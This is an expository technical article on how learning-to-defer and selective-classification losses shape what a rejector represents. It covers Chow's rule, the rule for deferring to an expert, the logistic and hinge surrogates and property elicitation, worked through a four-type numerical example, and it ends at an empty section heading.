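# What learning-to-defer and selective-classification losses train a rejector to represent

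## What are a rejector, a surrogate loss and learning to defer?

An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when the correct label is doubtful. Classification with a reject option lets the system decline to answer by adding a second component, the rejector, which decides for each input whether to keep the classifier's label or send the case elsewhere. C. K. Chow studied the idea for character recognition in 1957. In that older line of work, called learning to reject, the system receives a fixed penalty each time it declines. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, sends those cases to an expert, usually a person and sometimes a larger model, and penalizes the system for the expert's mistakes.

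*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each image, the rejector chooses whether the classifier or a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The true label might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert is a single radiologist who took no part in it, so the expert can be wrong. The expert may also have information the classifier lacks.

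Here x is an input, y is its true label (one of K classes), h(x) is the classifier's label and m is the expert's label. The rejector is a function r(x), and a positive value means reject or defer. Some papers use the opposite sign, and some let r take only the values 0 and 1.

What r(x) represents depends on the loss function minimised in training. It might track the classifier's chance of error, which would fit the goal Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) describe in *SelectiveNet* of models that "know what they do not know". It might instead track the ambiguity of the data or the expert's accuracy. It might also track none of these and only separate the inputs to answer from the inputs to pass on.

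### An example with four types of input

Two probabilities describe the problem at each input x. The label probability η(x) is how likely each label is given x, and the expert accuracy α(x) is the chance that the expert is right given x. A third quantity, the conditional risk, depends on the classifier h. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines it for any classifier as the expected loss of h at x. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, the conditional risk is the probability that h(x) is wrong.

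Suppose there are two classes and four equally common types of input, and the classifier is already trained and fixed.

| Input type | Probability of the likelier label | Fixed classifier's error | Expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

On types A, B and D the classifier picks the likelier label, so its error comes only from ambiguity in the data. On type C the data are nearly unambiguous, but the classifier picks the wrong label. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, distinguish data ambiguity from classifier error because a model from too limited a family can misclassify inputs whose label is almost certain.

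Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. If this classifier answers everything, its coverage is 1 and its selective risk is 0.425. If it answers only A and D, coverage falls to 0.5 and selective risk to 0.175. Neither number is very informative alone, because a system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer inputs. Some methods, such as SelectiveNet, therefore set a target coverage and minimise selective risk while meeting it. Most of the theory instead assigns a penalty to declining.

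### The two target losses

In learning to reject, the price is a constant c. The loss on one example is

1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) ≤ 0] + c · 1[r(x) > 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The system pays 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one and c for declining. In learning to defer the expert's error takes the place of c:

1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) ≤ 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) > 0].

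In learning to defer, the loss is 1 whenever whoever answers, the classifier or the expert, is wrong. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats learning to defer and selective classification as cases of one general loss, with one penalty for the classifier's answer and another for the expert's. The expert's penalty can include a charge for consulting the expert as well as for the expert's errors. A constant rejection penalty c behaves like an expert who is right with probability 1 − c on every input.

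In the example, that substitution changes the better decision on type D, even though the classifier and labels stay the same. Let c = 0.2, and suppose types B and C are rejected. The average loss is 0.1875 under either definition, because the expert's error rate on those two types is also 0.2. If D is rejected as well, the rejection loss falls to 0.1625, because c is lower than the classifier's error rate of 0.30 on D. But the deferral loss rises to 0.225, because the expert's error rate on D is 0.45.

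No training set contains the numbers in the table. A record for learning to defer consists of an input, a label and one answer from the expert. It can show that the expert was right on one X-ray, but not that the expert is right on 80% of X-rays like it. Any probability that r(x) represents must be learned from many such single outcomes by minimizing the loss.

### Why training needs a surrogate

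Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes when each parameter moves slightly, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. This doesn't work on the target losses because their slope is zero almost everywhere. They depend on r(x) only through its sign, so changing r(x) from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss jumps at zero.

Minimising the deferral loss is hard in general, even without gradients. Mozannar and colleagues studied about the simplest case, two classes with a linear classifier and a linear rejector, and assumed that some such pair makes no errors. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with error below one half by any fixed margin, unless the complexity classes NP and RP coincide, which few theorists expect. The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. The system then outputs 1 only where the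 rejector keeps the input and the classifier outputs 1. This region is the intersection of two half-spaces, and learning such an intersection from labelled points was already known to be hard. Without deferral the task is easy, because linear programming finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists. Mozannar and colleagues also minimise the deferral loss exactly for linear models with a mixed-integer program, but only on problems of moderate size.

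The usual way out is a surrogate loss: a smoother function that gradient methods can minimise, chosen so that low values of it go with low values of the target. Mozannar and Sontag gave the first one for learning to defer with more than two classes that provably leads to the right decisions. Their network produces K + 1 scores, one for each class and one for deferring. A softmax function turns these into positive numbers p that sum to 1, and the loss on one example is

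−log p_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log p_defer(x).

The first term falls as the probability of the true class rises. The second term applies only to examples the expert got right, and it falls as the probability of deferring rises. At test time, the system takes the option with the highest score. For learning to reject, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) derives the same form from the target loss, with the constant 1 − c replacing the expert's record of right and wrong answers.

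### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate is worth minimising only if driving its expected value towards its minimum also drives the expected target loss towards its minimum. It is consistent if this holds for every data distribution. Some results also bound how far the target loss can be above its minimum for a given excess in the surrogate loss. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider a system that chooses among fixed experts, where the target loss from choosing any expert is at most 1. For the standard softmax surrogate, they bound the excess target loss by twice the square root of the excess surrogate loss. A surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum therefore guarantees a target loss within 0.02 of its minimum. A surrogate loss within 0.01 guarantees only 0.2, which is a weak guarantee when declining itself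 incurs a loss of 0.2.

Consistency in this sense assumes that r and h can be any functions and that data are unlimited. As Mao points out, it gives no guarantee for a restricted family of models, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

The other limit matters more for what a rejector represents. Consistency concerns decisions. It requires the right option to have the highest score and leaves the size of the scores open. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, discuss a consistent surrogate, published by Mao and co-authors in 2025, that makes this plain. With one expert the loss is 1 minus the probability that the network places on acceptable options, meaning the true class plus, if the expert was right, deferring. Averaged over labels and expert answers, that is

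1 − Σ_k η_k(x) · p_k(x) − α(x) · p_defer(x).

This is linear in p, so putting all the probability on the option with the largest weight minimises it. For type A, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05 for the two classes and 0.90 for deferring. For type D, they are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.55. In both cases the optimum puts probability 1 on the likelier class. These decisions are right, but the optimal output is the same for a type with 5% unavoidable error as for one with 30%.

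Even when the optimum contains a probability, a trained network's scores can give an invalid estimate of it. At the optimum of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the ratio p_defer / (1 − p_defer) equals the expert's accuracy. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a network with this loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was good at five of the classes and poor at the rest. The ratio was above 1, and so not a valid probability, on 39.4% of the test images. This is compatible with the consistency proof, which describes the exact minimum, because a trained network may not reach that minimum. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, therefore treat valid probability estimates as a requirement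 in addition to consistency.

"Calibrated" has two meanings in this literature. In the theory papers, a surrogate is calibrated if, at each input x, an expected surrogate loss close to its minimum guarantees that the expected target loss is also close to its minimum. For unrestricted functions this implies consistency, but it is not a property of probabilities. In forecasting, stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out true. Verma and Nalisnick use the word both ways, proving that their own loss is a calibrated surrogate and then measuring how far the network's estimates of expert accuracy differ from observed frequencies. Below, "calibrated" has only the forecasting meaning.

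### A yes or no, an ordering, a probability

At minimum, r(x) represents a yes or no through its sign, and its size has no meaning. That is enough to run the system only at the value of c it was trained for. At c = 0.2, the rejection loss for the fixed classifier is lowest if the rejector rejects B, C and D. If c rises to 0.35, the classifier should answer D, where its error is 0.30, but still not B, where its error is 0.40. A yes-or-no score trained at c = 0.2 puts B and D on the same side of the threshold and can't be used to tell them apart.

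Franc and colleagues call a score a proper uncertainty score if it ranks inputs in the same order as their conditional risk. They prove that such a score, with a suitable threshold, is enough to build the best selection rule for a given classifier. The score does not determine the threshold, so one needs labelled data to find the score value at which the risk passes a given level, such as 0.35.

If the score is a probability, r(x) or some known function of it equals the risk, so one can compare it directly with any penalty for rejecting or with any other expert's risk. It also determines how inputs rank and whether to reject each one. Calibration alone is a weaker property. In the example, a score of 0.425 on every input is perfectly calibrated for the classifier's error but useless for choosing among inputs. A score of 0.225 on A and B and 0.625 on C and D is also perfectly calibrated, since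 these are the true average errors of the two groups, yet it ranks B as safer than D when the reverse is true. Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibrating with any function that preserves order leaves the ranking, and therefore the set of accepted inputs at each coverage, unchanged.

None of these specifies whose risk the score measures, and in the example the possible choices rank the types differently. By the ambiguity of the data, A and C tie as the safest, followed by D and then B. By the fixed classifier's error, the order from safest to riskiest is A, D, B, C, so C moves from joint safest to riskiest. By the expert's error, A is safest, B and C tie, and D is riskiest. A score may also combine these risks. For example, the classifier's error minus the expert's is how much deferring would reduce the error, which is −0.05 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.75 for C and −0.15 for D. These values are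 exact and meaningful, but D has the lowest even though the classifier errs on D six times as often as on A.

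## What does the best possible rejector depend on?

The target loss, the label probabilities η(x), and the expert accuracy α(x) together determine the best decision at every input. A consistent surrogate must reproduce these decisions at its minimum, so they set the least that a rejector has to respond to, though its score may contain more.

### Chow's rule

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) applies statistical decision theory to recognising characters corrupted by poor printing or noise. The optimal system minimises either the expected loss, under weights chosen in advance, or the error rate at a given rejection rate. If each rejection incurs a fixed loss c, the rule is to reject an input when its conditional risk exceeds c. Franc and colleagues trace this version to Chow's work of 1970.

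The system's expected loss is an average of its expected losses at each input x. If r can be any function, the decision at one input doesn't constrain the decision at another, so we can minimize the expected loss at each x separately. Let e_h(x) be the conditional risk of the classifier h, which here is 1 minus the true probability of the label that h picks. The expected loss at x is e_h(x) if the classifier answers and c if the system rejects. Rejecting is therefore better when e_h(x) > c, and both choices have the same expected loss when e_h(x) = c.

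This argument holds even if h is a poor classifier. Franc and colleagues make the same point for any fixed h. They also show that the rule keeps this form, with a different threshold, when a target for risk or coverage replaces the cost c.

Now suppose that h is free as well. Its labels affect the loss only at inputs it answers, and at those inputs the best label is the likeliest one. The lowest risk available at x is therefore 1 − max_k η_k(x), and the rule becomes

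reject when max_k η_k(x) < 1 − c.

The formula no longer includes the classifier, because the ideal classifier makes only the errors that no classifier could avoid, and the rejector has only those to guard against. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) stress in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* that the optimal rejector here must depend only on the top label probability. With three classes, label probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 lead to the same decision as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, at any value of c.

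Ni and colleagues also assume that c is below one half. With two classes, the most likely label always has a probability of at least one half, so the joint optimum never rejects when c is higher. A fixed classifier can be wrong more than half the time on some inputs. The one in the example is wrong on 95% of type C, so Chow's rule for that classifier rejects type C at any c below 0.95.

### The rule for deferring

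In learning to defer, the expert's error 1 − α(x) takes the place of c, and the same proof goes through. With a fixed classifier, the system should defer when e_h(x) is at least 1 − α(x), that is, when the expert is at least as likely as this classifier to be right. With both parts free, it should defer when

α(x) ≥ max_k η_k(x).

This is the rule that Mozannar and Sontag prove. They send ties to the expert, which doesn't affect the loss.

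*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the fixed-classifier rule for a general loss and adds a penalty for each consultation of the expert. The system defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least that penalty.

The table applies all four rules to the example, with a rejection cost of 0.2 and an expert consultation cost of 0. "Both free" means the classifier is the ideal one.

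| Type | Ideal classifier's error | Fixed classifier's error | Expert's error | Reject, both free | Reject, classifier fixed | Defer, both free | Defer, classifier fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | no | no | no | no |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | no | yes | no | yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | yes | yes | no | no |

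For rejection, the average loss is 0.125 when both the classifier and the rejector can vary, and 0.1625 when the classifier is fixed. For deferral, the losses are 0.15 and 0.1875. These gaps are small because the rejector for the fixed classifier rejects or defers type C, so the classifier doesn't handle it.

Pairing the fixed classifier with the rejector from the joint optimum is much worse. That rejector leaves type C inputs to the classifier, which nearly always gets them wrong. The rejection loss rises to 0.35, compared with 0.2 for rejecting every input. The deferral loss rises to 0.375, compared with 0.2375 for deferring every input to the expert. A rejector that is optimal for the data and the expert can therefore still do harm when paired with a flawed classifier.

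A proof in the supplementary material for *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* uses this mismatched pair to bound the loss of a system that learns its rejector after its classifier. The bound has one part for the rejector's shortfall and another for the classifier's excess error over the ideal classifier. In the example, the classifier's excess error is 0.90 on a quarter of the inputs, or 0.225 overall, which exactly equals the mismatched pair's excess deferral loss over the joint optimum. The best rejector for the fixed classifier reduces that excess deferral loss to 0.0375, so most of the damage from the faulty classifier is avoidable here, but only if the rejector responds to the classifier's faults.

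The best rejector for a fixed classifier and the best rejector for the ideal classifier can defer entirely different inputs. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) limits the share of inputs that may go to a human, and proves that for any fixed model the best policy defers the inputs where the model's expected loss minus the human's exceeds a threshold. If the limit is one quarter, the best policy for the fixed classifier defers type C, where this difference is largest, while the best policy for the ideal classifier defers type B, the only type where the difference is positive.

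### Type C, where ambiguity and unreliability part

A classifier's conditional risk at x is the ideal classifier's risk plus this classifier's excess risk over the ideal. Type C's risk of 0.95 includes 0.90 of excess risk, and the other types have none.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, use "regret" for the amount by which a predictor's risk at x exceeds the ideal predictor's risk there. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) splits the risk in the same way. Franc and Paplham call Chow's rule for the ideal classifier "aleatoric", the usual word for uncertainty that comes from randomness in the data, and object that the rule assumes complete knowledge of the distribution.

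The running example in Franc and Paplham's paper, a regression task with squared loss, shows how much the components can differ. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them fall between −3 and 3, but the noise in the target is smallest at x = −8. With a rejection cost of 1, Chow's rule for the ideal predictor accepts only inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3. Fewer than one input in a thousand falls in that range, so a training set of ten examples will almost certainly contain none. The rule therefore accepts the inputs about which a model trained on those ten examples has the least information. Like type C, these inputs have little noise and a large potential for model error.

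Franc and Paplham propose rejecting inputs based on regret alone. Since a real system does not know the true distribution, they average the regret over the distributions that remain plausible given the training data. In the four-type example, the true probabilities are known, and a regret threshold of 0.2 would reject only type C. It would accept type B, where the classifier is wrong 40% of the time, because no classifier could do better. With a fixed classifier, both target losses instead penalize an error equally whether it comes from the data or from the classifier.

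If the classifier is ideal, we cannot tell from a rejector's decisions alone which quantity it follows. At any joint optimum, the rejector is also the best one for its classifier, since a better one would lower the loss. "Reject when this classifier is too likely to be wrong" and "reject when the data are too ambiguous" then describe the same set of inputs. This remains true even though, as Franc and colleagues note, the classifier's labels on rejected inputs are arbitrary. On type B, an optimal classifier could pick either label, with an error of 0.40 or 0.60, and both exceed the cost of 0.2. The two descriptions disagree on an input like type C, where the classifier does worse than the data require.

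Chow's rule uses true probabilities, but in practice people often substitute a model's estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Type C could be an extreme case. If the fixed classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the wrong label, the rule with estimated probabilities accepts the input. Accepting happens to match the joint optimum, but it is the worst available decision for this classifier.

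### How an expert can beat the best classifier

On type B the expert is right 80% of the time, while the best possible classifier is right 60% of the time. An expert who saw only x could not do this. Suppose such an expert gives label k with probability q_k(x). Once x is fixed, the answer has no further connection with the true label, so

α(x) = Σ_k q_k(x) · η_k(x).

This is a weighted average of the label probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If α(x) is above max_k η_k(x), the expert's answer must depend on information that is not in x.

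Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by giving the expert a separate source of information, z. For type B, z could be a fact in the patient's history that divides the cases into two equal halves. The first label has a probability of 0.9 in one half and 0.3 in the other. For a classifier that cannot see z, the first label's probability is the average, 0.6. An expert who sees z picks the first label in the first half and the second in the other, and is right with probability 0.9 and 0.7 respectively, or 0.8 on average.

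The rejector does not receive z as input either, so it can only learn that the expert does well on inputs like this one. It therefore defers on both halves, although the expert and the classifier give the same answer in the half where the first label has probability 0.9. Mozannar and Sontag describe a similar case, a cluster of inputs whose classes can be separated only with the expert's extra information. Even unlimited data would not help the classifier there, and the difficulty for the rejector is locating the cluster.

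Deferring can therefore never lower the error when the classifier is ideal and the expert sees only x. At the joint optimum, all the benefit of deferral comes from information that the expert has and the classifier cannot get. With a fixed classifier, deferral can also help by avoiding errors that a better classifier would not make. On type C, the expert's accuracy of 0.80 is below the 0.95 that x allows, so this expert may know nothing beyond x and still be far more accurate than the classifier. The fixed-classifier rule defers both types, B because of the expert's extra knowledge and C because the classifier is worse than it could be.

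When experts vary, the best rejector depends on how often the one who will receive the case is right. If three in five radiologists would label an image correctly, α(x) is 0.6 for a radiologist chosen at random, even though a majority vote would probably be right. For squared loss, Okati and colleagues similarly prove that replacing the humans' varying predictions with their average gives a biased estimate of the system's loss.

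### Why the system may keep an input the classifier handles badly

Chow's rule rejects type D at c = 0.2, but the deferral rule keeps it because the expert does even worse on it than the classifier. Keeping an input therefore shows only that the classifier does better on it than the expert, and both may do poorly.

The decision can also change while the data and the classifier stay the same. Montreuil and colleagues show that, with several experts, the joint optimum depends only on the largest label probability and the largest expert accuracy. If a second expert who is right on 75% of type D joins, the system should start to defer type D.

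*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies this comparison in cascades, where a small model answers first and a deferral rule decides whether to call a larger one. Many cascades defer whenever the small model's confidence is low. This rule can fail even if that confidence is exactly the small model's probability of being right. If the larger model is a specialist, nearly perfect on some inputs and close to guessing on the rest, the rule sends it some inputs on which it does worse than the small model. Where random label noise leaves both models at chance, the call to the larger one is wasted.

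Jitkrittum and colleagues give a condition under which the small model's accuracy is enough to decide which inputs to defer. Ranking inputs by that accuracy must give the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two models' accuracies. This holds if the larger model is equally accurate on all inputs. A constant rejection cost is such a case, so a score for learning to reject can rank inputs by the classifier's own risk and still be optimal. The condition fails in the four-type example because the expert is much weaker on type D than on type A. Suppose a regulation requires the expert to decide exactly three quarters of the inputs. Sending the expert the inputs on which the fixed classifier is most often wrong leaves the classifier with type A and gives an average loss of 0.225. Sending type A to the expert and leaving the classifier with type D reduces the loss to 0.20.

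## Which losses teach a probability, and which only a yes or no?

With a fixed classifier and a constant rejection cost c, the optimal decision at x depends only on whether the classifier's error probability at x is above or below c. Minimizing any consistent surrogate gets this comparison right. The optimal score also determines the error probability itself for some surrogates but not others, depending on the shape of the loss.

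### What a loss elicits

In statistics and economics, using a loss to obtain information about a distribution is called property elicitation. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2022) defines a property as a rule that assigns one or more outputs to each probability distribution over outcomes. A loss elicits the property if, for every distribution, the outputs that minimise the expected loss are exactly the ones the rule assigns.

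Let y be 1 if an event with probability p happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model outputs a number u and its loss is (y − u)², its expected loss is p(1 − u)² + (1 − p)u², which is smallest at u = p. Squared error therefore elicits the probability. If the model must instead output 0 or 1, and its loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, its best output is the more likely outcome. This loss elicits only the mode, because the best output is the same whether that outcome has probability 0.51 or 0.99.

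The target loss for rejection is similarly coarse. The event is now a classifier error at x, which has probability e. When c = 0.2, the best output is "reject" whether e is 0.21 or 0.95.

With a surrogate loss, the rejector outputs a real-valued score instead, and the system rejects when that score is positive. For minimizing the surrogate to give the correct decision, an error probability above c and one below c must never share an optimal score. Two error probabilities on the same side of c may have the same optimal score or different ones. A surrogate can therefore elicit more detail about the error probability than the target loss does, but not less.

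Elicitation is a weaker requirement than consistency. It describes only exact minimisers, whereas consistency also covers scores that come close to the minimum (*Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates*, 2021).

### One classifier under four surrogates

Take a function φ(z) that falls as z rises, and put it in place of the two indicators in the target loss:

1[h(x) ≠ y] · φ(r(x)) + c · φ(−r(x)).

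Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, analyse this loss for a classifier that is already fixed. The first term applies only to the classifier's mistakes and falls as r rises. The second applies to every example and grows with r. The expected loss at x is

e · φ(r) + c · φ(−r).

Where φ is smooth, the slope of this expression is zero at the minimum, so

e / c = φ′(−r) / φ′(r).

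The score r determines e if each value of r gives a different value of the ratio on the right. For the logistic loss, φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), the ratio equals exp(r), so the optimal score is r = log(e/c) and e = c · exp(r). For the exponential loss, φ(z) = exp(−z), the ratio is exp(2r), so the optimal score is half the logistic one. The squared loss, φ(z) = (1 − z)², gives r = (e − c)/(e + c), so e = c(1 + r)/(1 − r).

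For the hinge loss, φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), the expected loss between r = −1 and r = 1 is the straight line e + c + (c − e)r. If e is greater than c, the minimum is at r = 1. If e is less than c, the minimum is at r = −1. How far e is from c changes the steepness of the line but not the location of the minimum.

The table gives the optimal scores for the four types of input at c = 0.2, in order of the classifier's error.

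| Type | Fixed classifier's error | Logistic | Exponential | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.60 | −1 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +1 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.33 | +1 |
| C | 0.95 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.65 | +1 |

All four columns lead to the same decisions. The scores from the three smooth losses also rank the types correctly, and each score corresponds to one value of e.

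This matters when c rises to 0.35 and the system should answer D but not B. With the logistic scores, moving the threshold from 0 to log(0.35/0.2), or 0.56, is enough, because 0.56 lies between the scores for B and D. With the hinge scores, one must retrain the rejector at the new cost. The new score for D is −1, and the two training runs together show that the classifier's error on D is between 0.20 and 0.35. Each further run at another cost would narrow the range.

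Dividing the expected loss by e + c turns it into a two-class problem in which one class has probability e/(e + c). The logistic score is the log-odds of that class. Mao and colleagues use this kind of conversion to prove that any φ with a suitable guarantee for two-class classification also has one for rejection. Their bound divides the excess surrogate loss by the rejection penalty c, so the guarantee weakens as c shrinks.

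The recovered error probability is exact only at the minimum of the loss. Elsewhere, the formula c · exp(r) can give values above 1, as it does at c = 0.2 for any logistic score above 1.61. If the classifier never errs on some type of input, the logistic loss has no minimiser for those inputs, because lowering the score always reduces the loss slightly.

The hinge loss also shows why elicitation is not enough for consistency. If the system rejected only when r was at least 1, instead of above 0, the exact hinge scores in the table would still lead to the right decisions. But if a rejector gave type B a score of 0.99, the system would answer, and its target loss on that type would be 0.40 instead of 0.20, even though its expected surrogate loss would be only 0.002 above the minimum. Finocchiaro and colleagues give the same counterexample for ordinary classification.

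### Proper composite losses and the link function

Ni and colleagues use Reid and Williamson's (2010) general definition of losses that let one recover probabilities. A loss is strictly proper composite if the scores that minimise its expected value are always Ψ(η), where η is the list of label probabilities and Ψ is a function called the link. Applying the inverse of Ψ to the scores recovers the probabilities. In the table's logistic column, log(e/c) acts as the link and c · exp(r) is its inverse.

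A score therefore estimates a probability only with the link that matches the training loss. Applying the logistic formula to a rejector trained with the exponential loss would give the geometric mean of e and c. For type B that is 0.28, whereas the true error is 0.40. This estimate would still lead to the right decision at c = 0.2, but at c = 0.35 the system would answer type B when it should reject it.

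The most familiar loss of this sort is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural classifiers, whose inverse link is the softmax function. The system rejects when the largest softmax probability is below 1 − c, so it needs no separate rejector. Ni and colleagues prove that this rule is consistent for any number of classes. Its excess target loss is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy. Because the loss does not include c, the same trained model can be used for every rejection cost.

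They prove a similar result for one-versus-all losses, which treat each class as its own yes-or-no problem. Here the threshold for accepting a label depends on φ, the loss used for each of those problems. At c = 0.2, a class score must exceed 1.39 with the logistic loss, 0.69 with the exponential loss and 0.6 with the squared loss. In their experiments, the one-versus-all logistic loss did worse than cross-entropy despite its guarantee. They suggest this is because its probability estimates need not sum to 1.

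Cross-entropy and the logistic rejector loss both elicit probabilities, but of different events. Cross-entropy elicits the label probabilities, and its exact minimiser gives the likelier label a probability of 0.95 on both type A and type C. The rejector loss elicits the probability that one particular classifier is wrong, which is 0.05 on type A and 0.95 on type C. A smooth loss therefore determines how much one can read from the score, but whether the score describes the data or the classifier depends on what the loss counts as the outcome.

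### Losses made of straight pieces

The ordinary hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not help with rejection. With two classes, its optimal score is +1 or −1, depending only on which label is more likely. Types A, B and D all get scores of the same size, so no threshold can separate the ambiguous inputs from the clear ones. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) give a necessary and sufficient condition for a convex surrogate to be consistent with a reject option when there are two classes. The logistic, exponential and squared losses all meet it.

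Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, repair the hinge loss by adding a second bend. Their system has a single function f(x), whose sign gives the label and which rejects when f(x) is close to zero. With labels coded as −1 and +1, and z = y · f(x), the loss is

- 1 − z(1 − c)/c if z is below 0,
- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1,
- 0 if z is 1 or more.

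Let η be the probability of the label +1. At f = 1, 0 and −1, the expected loss is (1 − η)/c, 1 and η/c. Multiplying by c gives 1 − η, c and η, the expected target losses of answering +1, rejecting and answering −1. Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that one of these three values of f is always optimal. At c = 0.2, type B, with η = 0.6, has expected losses of 2, 1 and 3, so its optimal score is 0. Type D's optimal score is also 0, although its label is less doubtful.

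Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, derive nearly the same loss by starting from the logistic loss. They observe that the optimal rule needs an accurate label probability only near the points where the decision changes, so they replace the logistic curve with straight lines that touch it at those points. The resulting solution is sparse, meaning that it depends on only some of the training examples. However, they note that the loss cannot give consistent estimates of any label probability other than the threshold values.

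When rejection and error costs are symmetric, this loss is a rescaled version of Bartlett and Wegkamp's, but the two papers put the rejection threshold in different places. The difference doesn't matter in theory, because exact minimisers take only three values and both thresholds fall between them. Grandvalet and colleagues compared the two rules on four small medical datasets, with a rejection cost of 0.45. At that cost, the optimal scores on their scale are −1.53, 0 and 1.53. Their rule rejects scores within 0.20 of zero, while a threshold halfway between 0 and 1.53 would be about 0.76.

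On the liver dataset, Bartlett and Wegkamp's rule rejected 34.5% of test cases and Grandvalet and colleagues' rule rejected 7.9%. On the Pima diabetes dataset, the rates were 24.3% and 6.9%. The average losses were close, at 30.9 and 28.8 on the liver data, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 5.1 over ten random splits. Cross-validation chose the other settings separately for each rule, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference in rejection rates. Still, many trained scores evidently fell between the optimal values, where their size has no meaning in the theory.

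Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, extend hinge-type losses to more than two classes. They argue that smooth surrogates "do much more than what is necessary", since the task never requires every label's probability. One of their losses gives each class a code of +1s and −1s and trains one score per position. Five scores are enough for the 26 letters of the alphabet. The optimal output is a class's code, or all zeros for rejection, and the system rejects whenever any score is too close to zero.

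Five scores are too few to represent 25 independent label probabilities. They are enough here because Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that c is at most one half, so at most one label can have a probability above 1 − c. The system only needs to determine whether such a label exists and, if so, which one it is. Training on a dataset of letters took 313 seconds with this loss, compared with 1,055 seconds for a one-versus-all hinge loss and 9,608 seconds for a third variant. When each system rejected 20% of the test cases, the errors were 0.6%, 0.1% and 1.4%, respectively.

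In the basic version of the coded loss, for c = 0.5, the all-zeros output is optimal whenever no label has a probability above one half. Two inputs with different most likely labels can then have the same optimal output, and no rule can recover those labels from it. Finocchiaro and colleagues use this to show that the loss is inconsistent for ordinary classification, which has no reject option.

Embeddings also explain why all these hinge-type losses behave alike. A surrogate embeds a discrete loss (one with finitely many possible outputs) if each output has its own point in the space of scores, the two losses are equal at these points, and each point is optimal exactly when its output is. Bartlett and Wegkamp's three values of f are such points, once the target loss is divided by c. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that every piecewise-linear convex loss embeds some discrete loss, and that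 every discrete loss has a surrogate of this kind. The first result holds because such a loss has only finitely many possible sets of optimal scores, so one point from each set is enough to define the discrete loss.

A surrogate loss embeds a target loss exactly when the two have the same lowest expected value at every distribution. For a fixed classifier, the lowest expected target loss is the smaller of e and c. The lowest expected hinge loss is twice that, so the hinge loss embeds the target loss multiplied by two. The lowest expected logistic loss is a smooth curve in e with no corner at c, so the logistic loss does not embed the target loss, although it is still consistent for it.

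Finocchiaro and colleagues describe a multiclass hinge loss by Weston and Watkins that embeds a loss over ordered groupings of the labels, which express different degrees of confidence. A piecewise-linear loss could likewise sort inputs into more than two or three grades of risk. But the number of grades would still be finite, so it could not give a different score to every level of risk, as the logistic loss does.

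In return, these losses have stronger guarantees. For any consistent piecewise-linear surrogate, the excess target loss is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. The constant is 2c for Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss with a threshold of one half. Bounds for smooth losses typically involve the square root of the excess surrogate loss instead.

### Training a separate rejector together with the classifier

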